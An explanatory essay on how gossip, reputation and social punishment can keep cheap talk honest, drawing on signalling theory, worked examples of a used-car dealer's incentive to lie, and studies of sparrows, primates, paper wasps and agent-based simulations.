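# Gossip, reputation and social punishment as enforcers of honest cheap talk

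## Why cheap talk needs an enforcer

Someone selling a used car usually knows its fuel economy, and the buyer usually does not. The seller can quote the true figure or a flattering one, and either takes almost no effort. Economists and evolutionary biologists study such situations in signalling theory, which uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They call the seller the sender, the buyer the receiver, and the car's true fuel economy the sender's private information, a fact that matters to both but that only the sender knows.

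The seller's remark is cheap talk, a signal that costs the sender nothing extra to send whether it is true or false. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) add that such messages bind nobody and that the listener cannot immediately verify them. The buyer can measure the car's fuel consumption after a few weeks of driving, but by then she has paid. Farrell and Rabin also warn that "cheap" does not mean inconsequential. Talk changes nobody's payoff directly, but it can affect what people do, as when a buyer believes the seller and pays more for the car.

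Whether the buyer should believe the seller depends on what he wants her to think. A sender and a receiver have a conflict of interest if the sender gains when the receiver believes something false. The seller does gain this way, because a higher figure brings a higher price. A friend who tells you which restaurant to meet him at has no such motive, because he wants you to find him. To compare such cases, theorists look for a signalling equilibrium, a pair of sender and receiver strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The seller's strategy is a rule for which figure to quote for each true figure, and the buyer's is a rule for what to pay after each quote. Honest quotes from the seller and trust from the buyer do not form an equilibrium, because a seller facing a trusting buyer does better by quoting a higher number.

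### How lying empties talk of meaning

Farrell and Rabin use the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks the two equally likely and has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one undemanding. He gains 1 if he puts an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 if he puts a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. Suppose Sally also does best in the job that suits her, gaining 2 in the demanding job if she is able, 1 in the undemanding job if she is less able, and nothing otherwise. A lie would put her in the wrong job, so she tells the truth when the employer asks, and her cheap talk gives him all the information he needs.

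Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that a less able Sally would also get 2 from it. If the employer believes her, she gains by claiming high ability (2 instead of 1). An able Sally makes the same claim truthfully, so the employer learns nothing from it and still considers the two types equally likely. On those odds, the demanding job is worth 0.5 to him on average and the undemanding one 1.5, so he gives her the undemanding job whatever she says. Since he ignores her, Sally gains nothing by speaking, truthfully or not. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the facts, the receiver ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

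The payoffs before and after the collapse show who pays for it.

| | Able Sally | Less able Sally | Employer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally tells the truth and the employer believes her | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The employer ignores what Sally says | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The would-be liar ends up with exactly what she would have got by being honest. The able applicant loses everything, and the employer loses a quarter of his average gain. Similarly, the owner of a really economical car cannot sell it for what it is worth, because every other seller would claim the same of theirs. All of them would do at least as well if lying brought no gain, but none of them can bring that about by being honest on their own. An enforcer could, by making liars later lose at least as much as they gained from lying.

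Cheap talk can still convey some information when the sender's and receiver's interests differ only somewhat. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows this for a sender whose private information lies on a scale. For example, a job applicant may want an employer to think her a little better than she is, but not want a job she cannot do. Precise claims then fail because she would exaggerate each one slightly, but rough categories can still work. If the employer recognises only "modest" and "strong", an applicant of modest ability may not want to claim "strong", because that would overstate her ability too much. The further apart the two sides' interests, the coarser the categories become. A car seller has no such reason to limit his exaggeration, because he wants the buyer to believe the best figure she will accept.

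Biologists make a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to calculate. Wacewicz and Żywiczyński (2018), in *Language origins*, trace it to work by John Krebs and Richard Dawkins in 1984. Animals that manipulate others with false signals tend to leave more offspring than truthful ones, so manipulation spreads. As it spreads, receivers that discount signals do better than those that heed them, and suspicion becomes the default. In experiments described in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), vervet and rhesus monkeys discounted signals on a smaller scale, not acting on an alarm call from an individual that had given a series of false ones.

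People mostly accept what unrelated people tell them without asking for evidence, and Wacewicz and Żywiczyński regard this reversal of the usual default as what most needs explaining about language. Part of the explanation may be that many people dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory implies they should. They cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk beforehand captured more of the possible gains from trade than theorists had calculated was possible for self-interested bargainers. So some honesty needs no enforcer. But where lying brings benefits and goes unpunished, people who don't mind lying do better than those who do, so something has to keep that advantage small for honesty to last.

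### Costly signals and free ones

Biologists usually explain believable signals as ones too burdensome to fake. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, proposed in 1975, holds that a peacock's tail is a trustworthy advertisement because only a male in good condition can bear its burden. The economist Michael Spence made a related argument about education and employers. *Cheap Talk* (2003), a chapter in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, adds the example of an antelope that leaps high in front of a wolf, which a slow antelope could not do. A false sentence, however, takes no more effort than a true one. Penalizing individual words would not help either. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows this with a language of six words (goat, rabbit, apple, one, two, three) that a man uses to ask a kinsman for food. To deter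 someone who needs one goat from asking for two, the word "two" must carry a heavy penalty, but that penalty is then too heavy for someone asking for two apples. Any penalty that keeps speech honest has to depend on the whole sentence and what it claims.

Lachmann and colleagues proved that an honest signal can take almost nothing to produce, provided that a false one would do its sender serious harm. A male sparrow's black bib, for example, varies in size with his fighting ability, and a larger bib takes almost nothing to grow. A weak bird could grow one, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. A peahen can't punish a false signal in this way, because the quality that a peacock advertises shows up, if at all, in the health of his offspring, long after she has chosen him. She must rely on a burden built into the tail itself. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect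 signals to need little effort where interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim, and to be costly elsewhere. Human talk among people who meet repeatedly mostly resembles the sparrows' case.

The evidence from animals is thinner than the theory. Lachmann and colleagues call the sparrow case somewhat contentious. Webster (2018) finds that deceptive signallers draw more aggression than honest ones in at least some species, and considers such aggression a plausible but little-studied mechanism for keeping signals honest. The general point has better support. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, reject the handicap principle and argue that signals stay honest because of the trade-off a cheat would face, whether or not honest senders lose anything by signalling. They rely partly on a 2022 laboratory game in which some players had more to gain than others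 from making a strong request. Requests were honest whenever exaggeration hurt the weaker players more, even when the strong signal was free or earned the honest player money. Making the signal expensive was not enough to produce honesty. They treat social punishment as one of several sources of such a trade-off, and it is the obvious candidate for ordinary speech, because producing speech imposes no physical penalty on lying.

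### The four links of enforcement

A sanction is any loss that others impose on a liar, from a lost sale to exclusion from the group. The enforcer may be a court, an angry buyer or a whole town that stops buying from the liar. In each case, a sanction requires four steps. Someone has to discover that the statement was false, trace it to the speaker, and remember it or tell others. Then somebody who knows has to act in a way that leaves the speaker worse off. The car buyer, for example, has to record her miles and gallons, recall that the fuel economy figure came from the dealer and not from the previous owner, and warn her neighbours, who then buy their cars elsewhere.

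Each link can fail while the others hold. Some claims are never tested. A dealer can safely say that the last owner drove gently, because no measurement will settle it. Tracing fails when a statement has passed through several people, or when the dealer can plausibly say he repeated in good faith what somebody told him. A tourist may know who cheated her but be unable to hurt his business, since she will not come back and knows none of his other customers. A whole town may know what a dealer did and still do him little harm if he owns the only lot for fifty miles or is about to retire. Biologists see something like the retiring dealer in animals close to death, which sometimes put more into sexual display than their condition warrants. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?* explains that such an animal has little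 future left to protect.

A lie brings its teller a loss only if all four links in the chain hold, so the chain is weaker than any one of them. If each link held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a lie would bring a loss only about 41 per cent of the time. The detection probability, which is the chance that a lie is discovered and traced to its teller, would be 64 per cent. Real liars probably fare better than this, because they can choose where to lie. A dealer who would never cheat the mayor may cheat a tourist. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to fall back on costly signals under conditions that match the weak places in the chain: one-time dealings, claims that nobody can verify, and lies whose gain exceeds the sanction a liar can expect.

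Researchers disagree about how well people detect dishonesty. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Critics reply that vigilance about honesty adds little to the reliability of what people say. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber 2013) answers that speakers' honesty is to a large extent an effect of that vigilance. The two positions imply quite different probabilities of detection, and a sanction that would deter a dealer who expects to be caught may have no effect on one who doubts that anybody checks.

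Honest communication here means communication reliable enough on average for listeners to gain by heeding it, so it can include some lies. Wacewicz and Żywiczyński observe that lies are even a sign of such trust, because nobody can deceive a listener who believes nothing. Számadó and colleagues maintain that signals can persist without being honest even on average. Alarm calls show how that could happen, since a bird loses only a little feeding time by fleeing from three false alarms but may die if it ignores one true alarm. Listeners tolerate many false signals when the occasional true one is valuable enough. Buyers of used cars have less reason to, since a false figure costs them about as much as a true one would save.

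Three further terms describe how the telling and the punishing can spread beyond the person who heard the lie. Gossip is passing on information about someone who is absent. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) defines reputation as the set of evaluations that other people hold about a person's qualities. Indirect reciprocity is helping those who are known to have helped others and, by extension, refusing those who have not. Together, these let a dealer lose customers he has never met. This is a reputational sanction, which works by changing what third parties believe about the liar, so that they withhold trust or help. Giardini and colleagues point out that most formal models of this process assume that everyone shares the same accurate knowledge of what each person has done. Gossip does not guarantee this, because it is cheap talk too, and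 a rival dealer has a motive to invent a story about fuel economy.

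## How a later penalty keeps a free signal honest

A dealer who is tempted to overstate a car's fuel economy can weigh what the lie earns now against what it may lose him later. Call the gain from the lie g, the detection probability p, and the loss he suffers if caught L. He keeps g either way, because the sale has gone through by the time anyone finds out. He suffers L only with probability p. On average, then, the lie leaves him better off by g minus p times L, and it does not pay when

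g < p × L.

Most of L is usually business that the liar would otherwise have gone on doing. Suppose the buyer is a small taxi company that buys a car from the dealer every month, and each honest sale earns him v. If the company leaves him, he loses v next month, v the month after, and so on. Later money counts for less than money now, partly because the company might have closed or moved anyway. The discount factor d is the share of its value that a sum keeps for each month of waiting. The lost sales are therefore worth v × d, plus v × d², plus v × d³ and so on, which adds up to

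L = v × d / (1 − d).

If the lie earns 500 dollars and each later sale earns 100, with d at 0.9, then L is 900 dollars and lying is profitable unless p exceeds 500/900, or about 0.56. A dealer who thinks he has an even chance of getting away with it will therefore lie. If the company warns four equally valuable customers and they leave too, L rises to 4,500 dollars and the threshold for p falls to about 0.11.

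| What happens after the lie | L, in dollars | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The company finds out before its next purchase and leaves | 900 | 0.56 |
| It finds out three months later than that | 656 | 0.76 |
| It finds out six months later than that | 478 | no value is enough |
| It finds out before its next purchase, but d is only 0.8 | 400 | no value is enough |
| It finds out before its next purchase and four other customers also leave | 4,500 | 0.11 |

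In the third and fourth rows the dealer lies even if he is certain to be caught, because the business he would lose is worth less than what he gains by lying. But a liar may lose more than sales. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) point out that a firm that breaks its promises to employees may damage morale, and that advertising that raises false expectations hurts the brand.

### Why honest speakers need pay nothing

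The condition allows honest signals to be free. Lachmann and colleagues begin their proof that honest signals can be almost free with an extreme case, in which animals can advertise any level of quality. Advertising up to its true quality does an animal no harm, but advertising more than that kills it. Every animal then advertises exactly its true quality, and none suffers the penalty.

Gentler penalties also work if they rise fast enough once a claim exceeds the truth. Suppose the dealer's car does 20 miles per gallon and each extra mile per gallon he claims adds 50 dollars to the price. To keep his claim at 20, the expected penalty must rise by at least 50 dollars for each mile per gallon he claims above 20, but it need not rise at all below 20. If it rose by 50 dollars for every mile per gallon claimed, starting from zero, he would pay 1,000 dollars for telling the truth and be no more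 honest. Honesty depends on how steeply the expected penalty rises at the true value, and the total an honest signaller pays can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Lachmann and colleagues tested this on two models that biologists had taken as proof that honest signals must be costly: Alan Grafen's model of males advertising to females and Charles Godfray's model of chicks begging for food. By choosing cost curves that turn sharply upwards near the honest signal, they kept the cost to honest signallers below 0.01 in Grafen's model and below 0.001 in Godfray's, where a chick's greatest possible benefit from food is 1. Grafen and Godfray had found higher costs because they assumed cost curves of a particular shape, which may still be right for some animals. If begging is costly mainly because predators hear it, a well-fed chick runs the same risk as a hungry one, and honest begging will be costly.

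Punishment by other people easily produces the sharp turn in the penalty that the theory requires, because a listener can compare the claim with the truth. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer. A buyer who was promised 30 miles per gallon and gets 20 may sue, hit the dealer or ruin his reputation, but one who was promised 10 and gets 20 will probably do nothing, though the claim was equally false. The penalty is therefore steep on one side of the truth and flat on the other.

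A later penalty also explains how words can have arbitrary meanings. "Thirty" is no harder to say than "twenty", so the effort of speaking doesn't connect either word to the size of the claim. A peacock's tail can't have an arbitrary meaning, because its meaning depends on what it takes to grow. But when listeners impose the penalty, any sound can carry a claim as long as they understand it. A workable penalty on speech also has to depend on the whole sentence, which listeners can judge.

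Penalties imposed by receivers may also keep signals honest for longer. When a signal is reliable because it is hard to make, natural selection favours individuals that find an easier way to make it, and the signal may stop being reliable. Signallers can't reduce a penalty that receivers impose, although a dishonest dealer can still try to make discovery less likely. Lachmann and colleagues described their account of language as a sketch that still needed a formal model of social enforcement and an explanation of why anyone would take the trouble to punish liars.

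### When honest people pay by mistake

Receivers also make mistakes. The taxi company's drivers may drive badly, get 16 miles per gallon from a car that can get 20, and blame the dealer. When Lachmann and colleagues added random error to the way receivers read signals, the sharp corner in the penalty curve became a gentle bend. Receivers sometimes punished honest signallers, so honesty was no longer free.

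To include mistakes in the dealer's condition, let e be the chance that an honest dealer is penalized by mistake. Honesty then costs him e × L on average, and lying doesn't pay when g < (p − e) × L. With L at 900 dollars and e at 0.1, an honest dealer loses 90 dollars a sale on average, and p must exceed about 0.66 instead of 0.56. If four other customers would leave too, L rises to 4,500 dollars and the same error rate costs him 450 dollars on a sale that earns him 100, so he would do better to say nothing about fuel economy. Gossip that raises L therefore encourages honesty only if the accusations are mostly true.

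The same uncertainty protects small lies. Overstating by one mile per gallon earns the dealer only 50 dollars, but his customers can hardly tell such a small shortfall from ordinary variation in driving. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect pressure towards precise and even redundant speech, because speakers can be punished for being misunderstood when other people impose the penalties.

### Withdrawing trust instead of fighting

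The taxi company punishes the dealer by leaving, which takes much less effort than a lawsuit. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser 2011) discusses a 2005 book in which William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki draw a similar distinction between animals that stop responding to a known deceiver and animals that attack it. They knew of no documented case of animals recognising particular individuals as habitual deceivers and retaliating. Attacks on sparrows with exaggerated bibs don't require such memory, because a rival can test the bib on the spot by coming closer or starting a fight.

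Withdrawing trust works only if the two meet again. In 2000, Joan Silk and two colleagues published a model showing that a signal that takes almost no effort to make can stay honest between individuals who interact repeatedly, even if their interests conflict and neither cares about coordinating with the other. Their example was the calls of female rhesus macaques, which they took to be honest signals of benign intent. A female who calls and then attacks might win one encounter, but the other monkey would have reason to ignore her calls afterwards. She would then lose peaceful encounters, just as the dealer loses L in sales.

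The evidence that the calls are promises of good behaviour is mixed. A thesis, *The grunt and girney vocalizations of free-ranging female rhesus macaques*, followed 19 adult females on the island of Cayo Santiago before and after the birth season. Calls increased sharply once there were infants in the group, and females directed most of them at mothers with infants. But when an infant was away from its mother, callers usually looked at the infant. The calls may be meant for the infant, in which case a mother who relaxes on hearing them is responding to a signal that isn't meant for her.

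In *Strategic Use of Affiliative Vocalizations by Wild Female Baboons*, Silk, Seyfarth and Cheney (2016) analysed 12,263 approaches among 64 adult females in Botswana. Females grunted in 28 per cent of approaches. The odds that a female would go on to handle a mother's infant were about 48 times higher if she had grunted, and the odds that she would behave aggressively were about eight times higher if she had stayed silent. Females also grunted less to their own mothers and daughters, who had little reason to doubt them. So the grunts are reliable, and baboons use them mostly when the other female might be uncertain. This fits the repeated-dealings model but doesn't confirm it. The model depends on a female who grunts and then attacks finding her grunts ignored the next time, and Silk and colleagues looked only at what happened within a minute of each approach.

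### Building trust in order to spend it

The dealer's g has so far been the same in every sale. In practice some lies are worth far more than others, and a good reputation makes the big ones possible. Joel Sobel took up this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985), three years after he and Vincent Crawford published their study of how much cheap talk can convey. In the 1985 model, the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy and can judge only from how reliable the sender has been. An honest record makes the sender credible, so even an enemy has a reason to tell the truth until, at some point, he gains more by using that credibility to deceive the receiver.

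Suppose p is 0.6 and L is 900, so the expected penalty is 540 dollars. The dealer quotes honestly in every ordinary sale, where a lie would earn him 500. After two years the taxi company trusts him enough to let him choose a new fleet, and a lie about those cars would earn him 10,000. The expected penalty is now far too small to keep him honest, and he got the order because of his good record.

The record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the company thinks a dealer is equally likely to be a friend, who never lies to it, or an enemy. If enemies lied in half of their small sales, three honest quotes in a row would raise the chance that this dealer is a friend from 50 to 89 per cent. If enemies are patient and lie in only one small sale in ten, the same three quotes raise it only to 58 per cent. The better the penalty deters lying on small matters, the less a dealer's honesty there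 helps the company predict how the dealer will behave when the stakes are high.

Sobel's theory still offers a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because the sender's wish to stay credible makes him useful in the meantime. A receiver can also limit the damage by controlling what is at stake. Atakan et al. (2020) consider an investor who first decides how much to save and then takes an adviser's recommendation on where to put it. By the condition above, the taxi company would be safe if it never gave the dealer an order on which he could gain more than 540 dollars by lying. But it would then never get his help with the fleet, where good advice would be worth most.

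### How lies come to light

All of this depends on p, and people are bad at spotting lies as they hear them. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges telling lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and mistook 39 per cent of the true statements for lies.

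If the taxi company dropped any dealer who seemed to be lying, those two figures would make p 0.47 and e 0.39 in the dealer's condition. The difference is only 0.08, so L would have to exceed 6,250 dollars to deter a 500-dollar lie. An honest dealer would lose his customer about two times in five, and the reason might have nothing to do with honesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a strong association (a correlation of 0.59) between judging that people are lying and thinking that they seem incompetent, so a fumbling dealer is at risk even when his figures are right. Learning which verbal cues matter may not help much. In a recent replication study, *I told you so*, people who knew these cues gave true statements somewhat more credit but were no better at identifying lies.

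Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that these experiments underrate people's ability to detect lies. Indirect measures, which don't ask for an explicit verdict, may pick up deception that people fail to report. They suggest that explicit verdicts might lag behind because, outside the laboratory, a mistaken accusation can damage the accuser's own reputation, and catching a liar often takes time and outside evidence. If they are right, a customer might gradually stop buying from a dishonest dealer without ever calling him a liar, so the dealer would lose that customer but nobody would warn the other four.

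Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies afterwards, from facts. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* asked students to fill in a survey, over ten weeks, every time they thought they had discovered a lie. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies, 61 per cent of which they had discovered without having suspected anything. For those unexpected discoveries, 83 per cent of the clues had nothing to do with the liar's behaviour. Nearly half of these non-behavioural clues were physical or documentary evidence, and the rest were mainly conflicts with what the student already knew, information from third parties and confessions. Earlier studies that asked people to recall a lie they had caught found almost the same share of non-behavioural clues, 82 per cent, although Sánchez and colleagues mention one study that did not find this pattern.

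Knowing why someone might lie helps most in judging whether they are lying. Sánchez and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which observers who could only see the speaker were right 51 per cent of the time, while those who knew only the speaker's incentives were right 97 per cent of the time. Observers with both kinds of information were right 76 per cent of the time, so watching the speaker made them less accurate. A car buyer may therefore do better to consider what the dealer gains from quoting a figure than to study his face.

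Lies often take time to be discovered, however. Only 43 per cent of the students' lies came out within ten minutes, and in one of the earlier studies most had taken hours, weeks or months. Delay weakens the penalty, as the table shows for the dealer. Surveys of this kind can't give a value for p, because they include only the lies that people found out about, and nobody knows how many others the same students believed.

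Liars are deterred by the chance of being caught, p, that they expect, which may be higher than the real one. For *Why Don't People Lie More?*, researchers in San Diego paid students to be convincing in two videos each, one true and one false, about a news event. The students expected viewers to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones. The viewers, who were paid to judge correctly, did little better than chance. Some people may tell the truth because they overestimate how easily others see through them. That would keep them honest only until they learned otherwise from experience, which frequent liars have the most of.

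### Claims that nobody checks

If nobody ever checks a claim, p is zero, so p × L is zero however large L is. The prospect of angering every customer in the county does not deter a lie that none of them will discover. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the same problem among animals, where nothing stops honest and dishonest signallers from sending the same signal if both face the same trade-off between its costs and benefits.

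A liar can avoid the penalty by switching to a claim that nobody can check. A dealer who fears that the taxi company will measure the car's fuel consumption can leave out the figure and say that another buyer is coming to see the car at four o'clock. The company can protect itself by ignoring such remarks, but then it also ignores the dealer who really does have another buyer coming. An honest record on fuel economy does little to support the remark, because a dealer out to cheat the company would also give honest figures if he expected them to be checked. One conversation can therefore contain figures worth believing and claims that carry no information.

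Repeated dealings offer a partial way around this. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, note that Silk and colleagues' 2000 model assumes that the receiver learns afterwards whether the signal was true. A parent bird usually can't find out whether a chick that begged was really hungry, but it can learn how often the chick begs. Suppose a chick is hungry 30 per cent of the time, and its parent feeds it whenever it begs, as long as it begs no more than 30 per cent of the time. Begging on a full stomach uses up part of this allowance, and food does the chick more good when it is hungry, so its best plan is to beg only then. Rich and Zollman proved that this is an equilibrium even when begging itself does the chick no harm and the parent never discovers a lie.

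If the parent's allowance is too generous, the chick uses the surplus to beg when it isn't hungry, and if it is too strict, the chick sometimes goes hungry without begging. Outsiders can also exploit the system. Rich and Zollman mention cuckoo chicks, which get reed warblers to feed them by begging faster than the warblers' own young do.

Counting claims would do less to keep a car dealer honest. The taxi company might know that about three in ten used cars have had one careful owner, and distrust a dealer who makes that claim about nine in ten. But while a hungry chick needs food more than a full one does, "one careful owner" raises the price of any car, whether or not it is true. So the company can limit how often the dealer makes the claim, but that won't make him choose the right cars.

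Where counting fails too, people can still use costly signals. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of conspicuous consumption, the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for showing wealth by spending it where others can see.

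## Who bears the cost of punishing liars

The taxi company loses nothing by leaving a dishonest dealer, but a buyer who takes the dealer to court gives up time and money, and most of the benefit goes to the dealer's later customers. Lachmann and colleagues left open why anyone would sue.

Suppose ten households will each buy a car from the dealer next year, and each will lose 200 dollars if he overstates the car's fuel economy. If any household sues him over an old lie, he will quote honestly to all ten. Suing costs a household k = 300 dollars. The table gives one household's gain or loss, in dollars, compared with a year in which nobody sues.

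| | Another household sues | No other household sues |
|---|---|---|
| This household sues | −100 | −100 |
| This household does not sue | 200 | 0 |

Each household does better by not suing, whatever the others do. So nobody sues, and the ten households together lose 2,000 dollars that one 300-dollar lawsuit would have saved. This is the second-order free-rider problem, the temptation to leave the punishing to others. Mathew (2017), who cites a 1986 paper by Toshio Yamagishi on the problem, describes second-order free riders as people who enjoy the benefits of cooperation without helping to enforce it.

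Cheaper lawsuits only reduce the problem. If k were 50 dollars, a household would sue if it knew that nobody else would, but it would still prefer somebody else to do it. Households that cannot coordinate may each choose at random whether to sue. In equilibrium, the probability that none of the other nine sues is 50/200, or 25 per cent, because suing and waiting are then both worth 150 dollars. The chance that nobody sues is then about 21 per cent. With only two households it would be about 6 per cent, so adding victims makes it more likely that the dealer goes unpunished.

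### Punishers who profit

The problem disappears if the punisher benefits from punishing a liar. Biologists have studied this possibility in the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*. Females have black facial markings, and in some populations those with more broken-up markings tend to be better fighters. Like sparrows' bibs, the markings take no obvious extra resources to produce. *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, in Science News, describes a 2004 study in which Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale altered these patterns with model-aeroplane paint. Rivals challenged the wasps with altered patterns, and those wasps failed to rise in rank. Fights were no worse for wasps whose paint left the natural pattern unchanged.

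Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, studied how a wasp could tell that her rival was bluffing. They staged 81 two-hour contests between nest-founding queens of similar weight that had never met, and treated only one queen in each pair. They gave some treated queens a face that put them in the top quarter of the population, others a hormone-like compound that makes wasps behave more dominantly, and others both. A control group received harmless versions of the two treatments.

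| What the researchers changed | Aggression from the rival | How the contest for rank went |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | The wasps settled it and kept to the result |
| Face only | Higher than in any other group | The wasps more often swapped ranks afterwards |
| Behaviour only | Low | Neither wasp submitted in more of the contests |
| Face and behaviour | Low | The wasps settled it and kept to the result |

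A face that signalled strength did a wasp no harm if she also behaved like a strong wasp. Tibbetts and Izzo conclude that rivals compare the face with the behaviour. A wasp whose rival looks strong but acts weak gains by fighting on, because she may reach a higher rank than she would by believing the face. The bluffer's punishment is a by-product of her rival's self-interest, so it doesn't require anyone to be generous. But in short contests over things of little value, wasps go by the face whether or not it is accurate, so a bluff can still work.

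The wasp evidence also varies from place to place. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, followed wild wasps at three sites in southern Spain and found no relationship between a female's facial pattern and her rank, survival during nest founding or number of offspring. An earlier study of Spanish wasps found no sign that they used the patterns to assess rivals, and in an Italian population the patterns did not predict rank or survival. The markings may be a signal only in some populations. The 2010 experiment shows that self-interested rivals can punish a bluff, but the Spanish results do not support the idea that such punishment keeps facial patterns honest throughout the species.

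People can similarly profit from punishing a liar if they can collect money from him. If a court made the dealer pay 400 dollars to whichever household sued him, that household would end up 300 dollars better off, so it would sue even if it didn't care about the other nine.

Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, simulated a society of such punishers. They divided 3,000 agents about equally into three castes that differed in aggressiveness and started with 100, 75 or 50 units of resources. Each agent signalled a caste, and 85 per cent began as liars. In each round the program picked two agents at random, and one saw the other's signal and chose to fight or flee. The agent from the more aggressive caste won any fight, and if both came from the same caste, the one with more resources won.

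Winners took more from liars than from honest losers.

| Winner's caste | Share taken from an honest loser | Share taken from a liar |
|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 100% |
| Middle | 50% | 75% |
| Low | 25% | 50% |

When an agent's resources fell below a tenth of their starting amount, a new agent of the same caste replaced it. The new agent copied the signalling strategy of the richer of two agents drawn at random from that caste. The agents had no memory and no reputations, so a liar lost only what the winner took on the spot.

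Clark and Kimbrough ran each version 30 times for two million rounds. With the penalties in the table, lying vanished from the middle caste and almost vanished from the other two, declining most slowly in the lowest. With the settings halved, lying died out in the middle caste, but about a third of the high caste were still liars at the end, and they held three to four times the resources of honest agents in their own caste. With the settings at a tenth, the high caste did not change. Clark and Kimbrough suggest that agents in the middle caste lie least because they face pressure from above and below, while a high-caste liar can lose only to another member of its own caste.

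The effect of mild punishment is hard to isolate because Clark and Kimbrough scaled down four settings together, including the agents' starting resources and the cost of fleeing. When all four were cut to a tenth, an average of one high-caste agent died in two million rounds, compared with more than 10,000 in the harshest version. Strategies in this model change only when agents die, so the high caste had almost no chance to become honest. The result for the halved settings is better evidence that lying can survive moderate punishment, especially among those strong enough to avoid most of it.

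In this simulation the winner always knows whether the loser lied. Human punishers often don't, and someone who collects money from liars has a motive to find lies where there are none. A court that awarded generous damages would have to examine buyers' claims as carefully as dealers' claims.

### Punishers who pay

In *Evolution of honest signaling by social punishment* (2014), punishing may lower the punisher's own payoff. The study used the Philip Sidney game, in which one player has some water and the other may ask for it. The player with the water cannot see how thirsty the other is.

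For example, suppose the players are siblings who each value the other's survival half as much as their own. Giving the water away lowers the giver's chance of survival by 0.2. The water raises a thirsty sibling's chance from 0 to 1, but it raises the chance of a sibling who isn't thirsty by only 0.2. Giving is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the giver if the sibling is thirsty and 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 if not, so the giver wants to give only to a thirsty sibling. But a sibling who isn't thirsty gains 0.2 from the water and loses only half of the giver's 0.2, so pretending to be thirsty is worth 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

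One remedy is to make asking cost more than 0.1, which a thirsty sibling would still accept. Another is to leave asking free and punish pretenders so that their expected loss exceeds 0.1. The 2014 study simulated evolution with four kinds of dishonesty and let individuals punish each kind. Punishing liars raised honesty substantially where the conflict of interest was moderate and signals cost little or nothing. Where the conflict was high and signals were costly, punishing greedy responses worked instead. Punishing timid or worried individuals brought no clear improvement.

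Much everyday talk among relatives and friends involves free signals and moderate conflict. A car sale fits these conditions less well, because the dealer and the buyer have far less interest in each other's welfare than siblings do. So the simulation gives the least support to punishing liars in dealings like this, where people have the most reason to lie.

### Outsiders who join in

A single customer who rarely buys from a dealer can do little to punish him. Suppose each customer buys one car a year, which earns him 100 dollars, and that money loses a tenth of its value to him for each month he waits, as before. If one customer leaves, he loses future profits worth only about 39 dollars to him today. He will therefore tell her a lie that earns him 500 dollars even if he is certain she will find out.

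Boyd and Sarah Mathew argued in *Third-party monitoring and sanctions aid the evolution of language* (2015) that monitoring and punishment by people outside a conversation make it easier for language to evolve. If the dealer has 60 such customers, five of them buy each month, so the 60 together are worth as much to him as the taxi company and the four customers it could warn. If half of his lies come to light, the 500-dollar lie becomes unprofitable once about 22 per cent of his customers hear of each exposed lie and leave.

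This works only if the outsiders learn about the lie and agree on what happened. If the buyer says that the dealer promised 30 miles per gallon and the dealer says he promised 20, the town may be split over whom to believe. Some neighbours will then think that a customer who leaves the dealer is punishing a liar, while others will think the customer is mistreating an honest man. Boyd discussed this kind of error in a talk announced by Harvard's *HEB Colloquium* (2018). When partners disagree about what each of them did, cooperation based on reciprocity breaks down, and the forgiving strategies that game theorists usually propose can repair it only if such errors are infrequent. Boyd proposed a strategy in which a third party arbitrates. This gives everyone the same verdict to act on, but someone has to take on the work of arbitrating.

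Outsiders also need a reason to punish, and one may be that others will punish them if they don't. Mathew tested this among the Turkana, herders in Kenya who have no central authority and rely on informal sanctions from peers to get men to join dangerous warfare with other ethnic groups. She told people short stories, and they disapproved of characters who left an offender unpunished and of those who punished unjustly or too harshly. The second attitude matters for honest speech because it discourages false accusations as well as lies.

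Disapproving of someone who stood by takes less effort than punishing the original offender, so the problem may shrink with each step away from the offence. But Mathew measured how people felt about imaginary cases, and feeling disapproval is easier than acting on it.

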